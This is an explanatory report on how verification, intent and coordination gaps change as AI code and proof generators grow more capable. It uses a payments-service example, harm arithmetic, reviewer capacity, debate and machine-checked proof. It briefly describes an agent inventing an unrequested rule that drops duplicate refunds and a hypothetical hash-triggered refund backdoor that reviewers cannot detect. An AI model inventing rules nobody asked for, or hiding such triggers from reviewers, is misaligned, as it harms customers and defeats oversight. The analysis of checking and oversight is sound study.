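# How verification, intent and coordination gaps change as AI generators become more capable

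## What the three gaps are

A *generator* is an AI system that writes code, text or proofs, or takes actions such as sending a payment or editing a database. People now give generators a good deal of work, and that work can fail the people who rely on it in three ways. In the verification gap, nobody checks the output well enough, and a mistake gets through. In the intent gap, the output matches the instruction, but the instruction left out something people cared about. In the coordination gap, several generators, teams or firms each do their own part properly, but the parts do not fit together. Researchers disagree about whether better generators will shrink these gaps or make them worse.

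*Generator capability* is the difficulty and length of the tasks a generator can complete. It differs from how much people use the generator, since a firm can run a weak one a million times a day. A *checker* is whatever judges an output, such as a person reading code, a proof checker, another model, or a test suite (a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones). A *specification* is the explicit statement of what an output must do, in words, tests or formal logic.

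### Three failures in a payments service

Suppose a company runs a payments service that looks up prices, charges cards, adds fees and issues refunds. The company uses several coding agents, which are generators that edit the code and run tests on it, to change the service at the same time.

The *verification gap* is the shortfall between the output that needs checking and what checkers can reliably judge with the time and money available. For example, an agent receives a written rule to charge a fee of 2.5% on the invoice total, rounded to the nearest cent. Its code instead rounds the fee on each item and then adds up the results. On an invoice of three items at $1.10, each item's fee is 2.75 cents, which rounds to 3, so the code charges 9 cents. Under the rule, the fee is 8.25 cents, which rounds to 8. Every test uses an invoice with a single item, where the two methods agree, and the human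 reviewer, who has forty other changes to read that day, misses the mistake, so it goes live. The definition includes time and money because a reviewer with a free afternoon would probably have caught the error, but the company cannot spend an afternoon on every change.

The *intent gap* is the distance between what people want and what they put into the instruction, test or reward. Suppose another agent is told to make refunds more reliable, and it adds a rule that silently drops duplicate refund requests. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of a business rule that an agent might invent. The rule works as designed and passes review, but a customer who returns two identical shirts sends two identical requests and gets the money for only one, which nobody wanted. Comparing the code with the instruction more carefully would not have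 helped much, because the instruction did not mention duplicates.

The last of the three gaps, the *coordination gap*, is the loss that arises between agents, people or institutions when each does its part well but the parts do not fit together. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One agent adds a cache, which stores recently used prices to avoid database lookups, and changes the existing update function to clear the stored copy whenever a price changes. The other agent, working from the old code, adds a bulk-update function that writes new prices straight to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without textual conflict. But when somebody uses the bulk function to lower a price from 100 to 80, customers keep paying 100 because that function never clears the cache. The company and its bank could produce the same kind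 of loss if each changed its message format on its own schedule.

Xia and colleagues also offer a clear criterion for this kind of failure in code. They run the same tests on each change alone and on both together, and count only the tests that pass with either change alone but fail with both. Such failures appeared in 97% of runs on tasks built to provoke them, and in one of 834 runs on pairs of changes that the maintainers of Django, a widely used web framework, had already accepted. Review may have removed clashes from the accepted changes, so neither figure is an estimate of how often agents break each other's work in practice.

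### Other names and other boundaries

None of these names is standard, and *verification gap* alone has several meanings. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) uses it for the observation that checkers which are accurate, inexpensive to run and hard to game exist only in formally grounded domains, such as proof checking and game rules. In *IACDM* (2026), a proposed method for AI-assisted software development, it means the difference between what a model can generate and what that same model can verify. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, defines a "Verifiability Gap" as the verification an auditor requires minus the verification the retained records allow. A bank that refuses a loan for good reasons can still have a wide gap in Han's sense if it cannot reconstruct the decision six months later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Measurability Gap", in which execution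 grows faster than reliable verification. This is closest to the problem of the reviewer with forty changes to read, but verification there means knowing whether the result is what somebody intended, so the term also covers intent.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses *intent gap* more broadly, to mean the whole gap between what a user means and what the program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or keeping none. By this definition, the rounding error and the refund rule would both be intent gaps. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two problems need different remedies. A better test exposes the rounding error, while somebody has to ask the refunds team about the shirts.

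*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding tasks for pairs of agents, defines the coordination gap as two agents doing worse than one agent with the same total workload. The boundary between this gap and the intent gap is blurry. *The Specification Gap* (2026) uses its title as the name for coordination failures between coding agents that work from incomplete specifications. In its experiments, a merging agent with the full specification recovered the performance of a single agent, which suggests that missing instructions contributed to the loss. But a penalty remained when both agents had identical information about how the code sets up its data, and the paper attributes 15.7 to 19.8 percentage points of the loss to coordination itself.

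The closest existing match to the three-part division is a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which sorted the failures of seven multi-agent frameworks into categories. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), about 42% of the failures concerned specification and system design, about 37% concerned misalignment between agents, and the rest concerned verification and stopping at the wrong time. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the first two categories and attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying models. These shares are a poor guide to what goes wrong when one person gives a single agent a task, because they come from systems with several agents, where ambiguous roles count as specification faults.

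### A similar phrase with the opposite sign

Machine-learning researchers also speak of a *generation-verification gap*, and there a wide gap is usually good news. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, illustrate it with a model that does better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?" Judging is then easier than producing. In the simplest definition, from *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the gap is positive when choosing among several of a model's answers gives a higher accuracy than taking a single answer. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, generalise this. Let J(f) be the average score of a generator f, and let a verifier g rate its answers so that the better-rated ones count for more or the worse ones drop out. Then

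gap(f, g) = J(f after reweighting by g) − J(f).

A positive value means the verifier contains information that the generator did not use, and developers can use that information to produce better answers or for further training.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for something bad: the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly on the first try, produces at least one correct answer in K tries for 90%, and has a verifier that picks a correct answer for 80%. The welcome gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points, and the unwelcome gap is 90 − 80 = 10 points. Together they make up the 30 points between the first try and the best of K, so with the generator and K fixed, a better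 verifier widens the welcome gap and narrows the unwelcome one by the same amount.

If the absolute welcome gap shrinks over time, that may just mean that the generator got better. Song and colleagues note that when a generator is already right 99% of the time, the gap can be at most one point, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle. They therefore also compute a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement.

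A wide gap in the machine-learning sense, where agents judge code better than they write it, would help the payments company narrow its verification gap, because one agent could screen another's changes. But the machine-learning measure leaves out how many changes arrive and what it costs to judge each one.

### Requirement, model, conformance and evaluation gaps

Two papers from autumn 2026 divide the same problems into different gaps. In September, Krentsel and colleagues described a loop in which an agent revises a program until an evaluator accepts it. They placed a requirement gap and a model gap outside the loop, where "model" means a model of the operating environment, and an evaluation gap inside it, which a sound formal proof could in principle close. In October, Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, kept the requirement and model gaps, added a conformance gap, and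 redefined the evaluation gap.

| Term | What lies on either side | Nearest of the three | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement gap (both papers) | What stakeholders want; what the written requirements contain | Intent | Fits well |
| Model gap (both papers) | Assumed operating conditions; real ones | Verification, mostly | Nobody may know about the condition that matters |
| Conformance gap (Sion and April) | Specification; program | None | It is the error itself, before any check |
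| Evaluation gap (Krentsel and colleagues) | The evaluator's acceptance; actual compliance with the requirements | Verification | Leaves out cost and volume |
| Evaluation gap (Sion and April) | Pass rate on tests the builder sees; pass rate on hidden tests | Verification | Is zero when the builder makes no errors, however weak the tests |

The model gap can be hard to distinguish from the verification gap. In Sion and April's illustrative payments example, a request times out, the customer's software retries, and the service records two transactions. A test exposes that fault. Their sample report then lists retries that reach several copies of the service at once as unverified, because the test environment does not include them. If those retries also caused a double charge, the fault would look like a verification gap, since the requirement (charge once) is clear and the tests ran under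 the wrong conditions. But if nobody at the company knew that such retries could happen, spending more on checking would not necessarily have found the fault.

Neither paper includes a coordination gap. Both treat the program as one object, so in their terms the stale price is a fault in the merged code that the tests missed. That is partly right, but testing only limits the damage from poor coordination and does not improve the coordination. If the tests catch the fault, no customer pays the wrong price, but the company still has two finished changes that it cannot ship together, and it must pay to redo one of them. The measure used by Khatua and colleagues counts this loss, because a pair of agents fails its task whenever the merged code fails the tests.

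### When the tests are wrong

The three-part division is harder to apply to code that passes every test because the tests are wrong. If the company's test for the three-item invoice expects a fee of 9 cents, the code returns 9 and passes the whole suite, but customers pay a cent too much.

The same code can be an example of an intent gap or a verification gap, depending on what the agent was told to do. If its only instruction was to make the tests pass, the tests are the specification and the code fully satisfies it. This is an intent gap, because the specification differs from what the company wanted. If the agent worked from the written rounding rule and the tests were there to catch mistakes, this is a verification gap, because the tests accepted a wrong output.

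The literature splits in the same way. Lahiri counts tests as the lightest kind of specification, and says that only the user can decide whether a specification is right. Krentsel and colleagues treat tests as checkers when they sort the faults of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark built from real GitHub issues. They put vague issue statements under the requirement gap and over-permissive tests under the evaluation gap. Outside software, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim in a research paper, the artefact that a tool runs, and the verdict the tool returns. For example, a proof checker can correctly accept a theorem that differs from the one in the paper.

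This ambiguity is a weakness of the division, and agents may make it common. Sion and April point out that when an agent writes both the code and the tests from the same misreading of the specification, the two agree but are both wrong. A workable way to classify a failure is to ask what people would appeal to in a dispute. If there is a written rule, it is a verification failure, and an engineer can derive a better test from the rule. If there are only tests, it is an intent failure, and the engineer has to ask the finance department.

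### Width and consequence

The width of a gap is separate from the harm it does. One measure of the verification gap's width is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. One can measure the resulting harm per output, in total, or as the chance of at least one disaster. Equally weak tests could miss a one-cent billing error and a bug that charges every card twice, though the second does far more harm. Even a serious fault may do no harm, because the condition that triggers it may never occur or a separate safeguard may stop the release. Krentsel and colleagues therefore distinguish the acceptance of bad code from misbehaviour after release.

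An experiment by Sion and April shows that a verification gap can be wide without having consequences. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, five times each, and wrote its own tests. The researchers then ran those tests on 46 deliberately faulty versions of the services, and on average the tests missed about 15% of them. Yet all 15 of the model's programs passed every visible and hidden test, so the hidden tests found no errors that the model's own tests had missed. On tasks hard enough for the model to make mistakes, the same weaknesses in its tests would start to let errors through.

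Greater capability can therefore change a gap's width and its consequences in different directions. A stronger generator may make fewer but subtler errors, so that a larger share of them goes undetected. People may also use it more and trust it with bigger jobs, and total harm depends on the number of outputs as well as the error rate. People may give vaguer instructions to a generator that is better at guessing what they left unsaid, and a company whose agents coordinate better may run more of them at once. Each of the three gaps raises two questions: does it widen or narrow as generators become more capable, and does the harm that comes through it grow or shrink?

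## How output volume changes what a gap costs

The harm that comes through a gap over a period, such as a month, is the product of four numbers:

H = V × e × m × s

V is the number of outputs that go to the checkers, e is the share of them that are wrong, m is the share of the wrong ones that the checkers miss, and s is the average harm a missed one does. Multiplying the first three gives the number of *escaped errors*, meaning wrong outputs that pass checking and go into use, and multiplying that by s gives the total harm. The formula is true by definition, so using it to predict harm requires assumptions about how the four numbers change. Greater capability should lower e, which is the main reason to expect less harm, but it can raise V, m and s.

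The formula covers all three gaps if "wrong" includes anything people did not want, so the payments company's dropped refund counts as well as its rounding mistake. For coordination failures, it makes more sense to count pairs of changes than single changes. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of changes. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190.

### The break-even condition

Let V′, e′, m′ and s′ be the values after the generator improves. Total harm rises if

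(V′/V) × (m′/m) × (s′/s) > e/e′

The combined growth in volume, misses and stakes has to more than offset the fall in the error share. The numbers below are invented and only show the arithmetic.

| Outputs | Share wrong | Wrong outputs | Share missed | Escaped errors | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20% | 40 | 4 |
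| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 5% | 10 | 1 |

The first row describes the weak generator, and the other three describe the strong one. The strong generator makes a fifth as many errors per output but produces ten times the output, so twice as many errors escape if the checkers are equally good. To keep the number of escaped errors at 20, the checkers would have to cut their miss rate from 20% to 10%. If the remaining errors are subtle enough that half get through, five times as many escape as with the weak generator. Detection rates must be measured to know which row is closest to the truth.

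The damage each error does affects total harm in the same way. In the last row, the number of escaped errors halves, but total harm still rises if the average escaped error does more than twice as much damage as before. That average has to cover only the errors that escape, since these may differ from errors in general. For example, if reviewers look hardest at the code that charges customers' cards, most of the errors they miss will do little damage.

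In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* there is a close relative of this identity:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v)L

L is the total work agents do, v is the share of it that people can affordably verify, τ is the degree to which agents' work matches human intent, and X is the resulting volume of unverified, misaligned work. The formula has no term for severity, and it assumes that checkers catch every error in the work they verify. The same paper also gives a reason a firm might knowingly leave work unchecked. The firm compares the cost of checking with its own losses if something fails, and other people bear the rest. After a double charge, for example, the payments company may have to give a refund and apologize, while the customer misses a rent payment. The firm therefore acts on a lower s than the one that belongs in the identity.

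### Per output, in total, and at least once

A stronger generator can reduce the harm per output while raising the total harm or the chance of at least one disaster. Harm per output is e × m × s, and in the second row of the table it falls to a fifth of its former level if stakes stay the same. Total harm is that figure times V, and it doubles. The chance of at least one disaster follows a different formula. If each action has a chance q of causing a disaster after all checks, then it goes safely with chance 1 − q, all V actions go safely with chance (1 − q)^V, and the chance of at least one disaster is

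1 − (1 − q)^V

If each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance, q, of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 100,000 actions is about 9.5%. If a better generator is ten times safer per action but people use it for ten million actions, that chance rises to about 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one is again about 63%, because some days would have more than one and others none. The paper approximates that chance as 1 by multiplying the two numbers, which actually gives the expected number.

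Their experiments show that a small test can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, first sampling one answer per request and then 10,000. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when sampled once, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare false alarms can inflate the results of the larger test. A judge that wrongly flagged, on average, one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag about 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

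Real actions do not all carry the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each query i its own probability p_i and computes the aggregate risk as 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where Π is the product over all queries. Often a few queries carry much of the risk, and a small test will probably miss them. A generator that fails 0.3% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing a test of 1,000 actions without a failure, and over 100,000 actions it would fail about 300 times. Jones and colleagues try to forecast such risks by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolating how the largest of those probabilities grow with the number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is useful for deciding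 whether a risk deserves attention, but the two generators in the example above also differ by a factor of ten.

Both formulas assume independence, meaning that the failure of one action does not change the odds for any other. This is doubtful when thousands of copies of one model work from the same instructions, since an input that makes one copy fail may make them all fail. Suppose the ten million actions run in 100,000 batches of 100, and every action in a batch fails or none does. With the same risk per action, the expected number of failed actions is still one. But the chance of any failure drops from 63% to about 1%, and any failure affects all 100 actions in its batch. Such correlation makes failure events rarer and larger, so a long period without one is weaker evidence of safety. Correlation matters more when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it would if the company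 could refund one customer the same day but not ten thousand.

The generator and its checkers can also have correlated failures. Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, and 20% if they have identical blind spots. For this reason, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* multiplies the rate at which agents drift from human intent by a penalty much greater than 1 whenever AI does the verifying. The size of the penalty is an assumption of the model, not an estimate from data.

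### What happens when reviewers run out of time

So far the share of missed errors has stayed fixed while volume grew. With human reviewers that is unlikely, because they have only so many hours. Suppose the payments company can properly review 50 changes a day. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random, review times vary at random and the reviewers work through a single line, the average time from submission to decision is

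1 / (50 − arrivals per day)

in days. With 40 changes arriving a day, that is 0.1 day. With 48 it is 0.5 day, so a 20% increase in arrivals makes the wait five times as long. At 50 there is no steady state at all. The reviewers can never make up the time they lose when few changes happen to come in, and the backlog tends to keep growing. At 60 arrivals a day it grows by about ten changes a day, whatever the company does about the order of the line.

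A queue lets no extra errors through, but it delays good changes along with bad ones, and a change that waits for weeks may no longer fit the code around it. Managers under pressure to clear the queue may tell reviewers to check only a sample, or reviewers may start to skim. Either way, the wait disappears but m rises.

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, models the case of sampling. Reviewers have a fixed capacity c and catch a share d of the bad changes they read. His model concerns changes that agents build on outdated project knowledge, but the algebra is the same for errors in general. Once V exceeds c, reviewers read only a share c/V of the changes, and the number of escaped errors is

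e × (V − c × d)

Suppose reviewers can read 50 changes a day and catch 80% of the errors they read. At 40 changes a day, they read everything and miss 20% of the errors. At 100 changes a day, they read half and miss 60%. If the share of changes with errors stays the same, a 2.5-fold increase in volume produces 7.5 times as many escaped errors. Even if that share falls from 10% to 2% as volume grows, escaped errors rise from 0.8 to 1.2 a day. Once reviewers are at capacity, each additional wrong change adds one escaped error, as it would if the company had no reviewers.

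This assumes that reviewers pick their sample at random. They do better if they can tell which changes are risky. Skimming may also beat the random sample, if a reviewer who spends half the usual time on each of the 100 changes still catches more than 40% of the faults, half the usual 80%. This seems plausible for a misplaced rounding step, which a reader may spot in the first minute. It seems less plausible for the stale-price fault, which nobody can see without first understanding how two parts of the code depend on each other.

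The company's only other way to keep the review share at 100% is to limit its agents to 50 changes a day. Gholinejad grants that this works but points out that it gives up the extra output. How strongly a firm would resist such a limit depends on why it wanted more output.

### Whether cheaper output means more output

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen after steam engines became more efficient. Economists call this the *Jevons paradox*, and several have applied it to AI. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that when software development gets cheaper, programs that were not worth building become worth building, including ones for a single person or a temporary need. The argument is about what could happen, and the paper does not measure how many such programs there are.

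The relevant measure is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought changes when the price changes by 1%. The usual test for a Jevons effect is whether a price cut raises total spending, which requires an elasticity greater than 1 in size. In the harm identity, V is the number of outputs, not the money spent on them, so a price cut raises V at any elasticity greater than 0 in size. With an elasticity of −0.5, for example, halving the price cuts spending by about 29% but raises the quantity by about 41%. Evidence against a Jevons effect therefore doesn't show that volume will stay constant.

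*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most careful estimate. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models and pay by the token, a small chunk of text. Several providers sell the same open-source model at different prices, so the paper compares one model's sales across providers on the same day. Its preferred elasticity is −1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, which does not clearly differ from −1. Some of that response is customers switching between sellers of an identical product, and some may come from OpenRouter's routing software, which takes price into account. Demand in the whole market should respond less. The paper therefore treats the result as evidence against a short-run Jevons effect, but leaves open a larger effect over several years, as firms find uses for the models.

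*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also found that overall demand was not very sensitive to price. It found some sign of a Jevons effect for the cheapest and fastest models, which people used for many more tasks as prices fell. Both studies use data from the same marketplace, so they support each other less than studies of separate datasets would.

Industry figures look more dramatic. *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Together, these figures imply that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. But models also improved during that year, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues found that the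 price of GPT-4-level performance fell about a thousandfold in two years, but the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. Improved capability may account for much of the new use. This distinction hardly matters for the harm identity, since stronger generators raise volume in either case.

A more serious problem is that tokens measure V poorly. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) splits the response to price into two parts, more use overall and more tokens for each use. Only the first clearly adds outputs that somebody has to check. The second may come from an agent rereading its own code before handing it over, which could lower the error share. The Bain analysts say that tokens per query have increased as agents take on more complex tasks, so the number of finished outputs probably grew by less than 450%.

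Longer tasks also complicate the count. If an agent that used to make ten small changes now delivers one large one, V falls to a tenth, but each output is more likely to contain an error, and the error probably does more harm. Gholinejad's model gives one reason why errors become more likely. If each piece of project knowledge has a 5% chance of being out of date, a change that relies on five pieces has a 23% chance of relying on at least one outdated piece, and a change that relies on ten has a 40% chance. The percentages are illustrative, an outdated piece does not always cause a mistake, and the paper promotes its author's own tool for this problem. The underlying point is still reasonable, because even a stronger agent that can infer more from the code cannot infer a decision that left no trace there.

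People may also trust a better generator with higher-stakes work. A company that once let an agent draft emails about refunds may later let it issue the refunds. Then s rises even if the agent handles the same number of cases and the checkers miss the same share of errors.

### Benefits, extra checking and limits to demand

People can be better off even when total harm rises. In the invented example, the weak generator produces 900 correct outputs and the strong one 9,800. If 40 errors escape with the strong generator instead of 20, switching to it is worthwhile as long as an escaped error does less than 445 times as much harm as a correct output does good, leaving aside the costs of generating and checking. If 100 errors escape, the threshold drops to about 111 times. Many one-cent billing errors would fall below that threshold, but a fault that charges every card twice probably would not.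 The comparison also assumes that the extra outputs are new. If agents take over work that people used to do, the people's errors disappear, and only the harm beyond what those errors caused counts as added.

As AI makes output cheaper, it can also make checking cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies the Jevons argument to evaluation and suggests that a firm that used to examine 10% of its transactions might examine all of them. Even a mediocre checker could then catch many more errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors in a tenth of the transactions catches 9% of all errors, while a machine that checks every transaction but misses half the errors still catches 50%. The paper offers this as a hypothesis and allows that routine checks might become plentiful while high-stakes ones stay scarce. It also notes that the full cost of a usable check includes more than the price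 of running the model. If a person has to investigate each alarm, a machine that raises many false ones can use up the hours it was meant to save. Gholinejad adds that having one agent review another's change raises capacity, but both may work from the same outdated knowledge.

People also want, and will pay for, only so much output. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and has since capped AI spending at $1,500 per employee per month. A budget only partly limits volume, because the same money buys more output when prices fall. The need for the work can also run out, since a payments service has only so many useful changes to make. In the invented example, the error share fell to a fifth, so if the miss rate and stakes stay the same, any growth in volume below fivefold reduces the total. A company that ran out of useful work at 3,000 outputs would see its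 escaped errors fall from 20 to 12.

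## Whether checking is easier than producing

A company can produce ten times as much code without letting more errors through if it can afford to check all of it properly. A common argument for optimism holds that it often can. It has three premises:

1. Many solutions are cheaper to check than to find.
2. The tasks people hand to AI are of this kind.
3. The checker knows what to check for.

If all three hold, a checker can be much weaker than the generator and still catch its errors, so a stronger generator would not by itself widen the verification gap.

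### Factoring, Sudoku and the class NP

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means trying one small prime after another, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes a single multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find the factors in a reasonable time. Similarly, solving a Sudoku may require guessing and backtracking, but checking a solution only requires looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, call this difference between solving and checking "verification asymmetry", a phrase they credit to Jason Wei.

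Computer scientists study such problems through a class called NP. A yes-or-no problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, such as a correctly filled grid, that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

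Finding solutions may also be easier than people thought. Many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the time needed to solve 3SAT, a standard NP problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that one of its models had found a faster algorithm. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c'è anche Kakeya*, two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are among those examining the proof. Even if the proof holds up, it would do little to weaken the optimistic argument, which requires checking to be easy but doesn't require finding to be hard.

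### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

An NP certificate can only prove that the answer is "yes". A correctly filled grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would prove that any large unsolvable puzzle has none.

Code has a similar asymmetry. One invoice with three items at $1.10 proves that the payments company's fee code is wrong, but correct invoices can't prove that it is right unless they cover every possible invoice. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

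Sometimes producing is easier than checking. Suppose an agent writes code that refunds every past payment if the cryptographic hash of a customer's note equals a stored number. A cryptographic hash turns text into a number, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. The agent can choose a secret phrase and compute its hash in a moment, but a reviewer who sees only the number cannot find the phrase, or even tell whether there is one.

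Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, shows that no automatic checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have the property or none do. One example is the property "never charges a card twice". For any program P that doesn't touch cards, an engineer can write a new program that runs P and then charges a card twice. The new program makes the double charge exactly when P stops. A perfect checker for double charges could therefore tell which programs ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

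The theorem rules out a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program, but the company does not need one. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program never charges a card twice. The company can tell its agents to write code simple enough for such proofs, require a proof with each program, and reject everything else, including the code with the mysterious hash. It will reject some good code, but the agent can try again.

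Some claims about every case do have certificates that are easy to check. Zhou and colleagues mention dual certificates, which show that a solution to certain optimisation problems is the best possible. For example, suppose an agent claims that its plan for a network of pipes carries as much water as possible, 70 litres per second. Nobody could compare the plan with every alternative, but if all the water has to cross a particular set of pipes whose capacities add up to 70 litres per second, no plan can carry more. The checker only has to confirm that all the water must cross those pipes and add up their capacities.

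### How a weak judge can check a strong prover

A judge who can ask questions can check more than a judge who only reads. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look the same to him, and a prover says that their colours differ. The judge puts the balls behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

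This is an *interactive proof*. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that a judge limited to polynomial time can use such questioning to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. That includes many problems with no known short certificate. The prover can have unlimited computing power and any motive, but the problem must have an exact mathematical definition.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Suppose one system gives a total for a list of 1,048,576 payments and the other says it is wrong. The first must then give a total for each half of the list, and the two must add up to its original figure. If that figure was wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too, so the second system picks a half with a wrong total and the process repeats.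 After 20 rounds they disagree about a single payment, which the judge looks up, having checked 20 additions and one record instead of a million records.

The method works only if the second system can identify which half is wrong. If the first can divide its argument so that nobody can locate the error, the honest side may lose, or may need far more computing power than the dishonest side. The two systems also have to be real opponents, because two that cooperate could agree on a false total. Finally, the judge has to be right about the last small question. The judge can check a payment against a record, but an argument about whether the company should expand into Brazil may end in a small question that the judge can't answer either.

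### Which tasks people hand over

Kinds of work differ in how soon and how clearly anyone can tell whether the result was right.

| Work | What settles it | How soon | What may stay unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Tests, proofs and use | Seconds for a crash, perhaps years for a security hole | What happens on inputs nobody tried |
| Mathematics | A proof that experts or a proof checker accept | Hours to years | Whether a formal theorem is the one people meant |
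| Business strategy | Sales and profits | Months or years | What another strategy would have earned |
| Long-term policy | Effects on people's lives | Decades | What caused them, and which ones count as success |

The premise that people give AI tasks that are easy to check holds for much of the code they delegate, some of the mathematics and little of the rest. In mathematics, how easy an answer is to check depends on its form. OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Parts of a policy proposal, such as its arithmetic and citations, are easy to check, but a proposal can pass those checks and still be a bad idea.

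The premise that checking is easier than producing may also become less true as generators improve. Developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can grade, so models may improve fastest at those tasks. People who have seen a model do well at them may then ask it for strategy and policy advice. A faster checker would not help much with advice whose results take ten years to appear.

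### Machine-checked proof

Formal proof is the strongest case for a narrowing gap. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the theorem and its proof are both code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A stronger generator therefore cannot get an invalid proof accepted by writing more persuasively. The kernel could have a bug, but independent checkers reduce that risk. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's claimed proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, passed three checkers written independently by different people.

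Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to be the laborious part of checking it, and stronger generators have made that much easier. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a Meta paper in May 2026 claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the result was sound. By November Anthropic said the job took 30 hours. The company Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Human reviewers had missed these errors, so here the more capable generators also improved the checking of old work.

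### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. On average, a result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

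*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. If that is a share of the 372 families, about 156 had one and 216 did not. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third, perhaps because it counts results differently. In August, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems, all with complete Lean proofs according to Quartz (2026). So in two months the number of formalised results grew about fifteenfold, but a backlog of more than 200 unformalised ones also built up. OpenAI could have avoided the backlog by waiting. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026).

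Errors turned up within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors could be much higher, since nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day. Some results also depend on others in the release. Leech and colleagues note that the claimed solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers relies on two other new, unconfirmed results.

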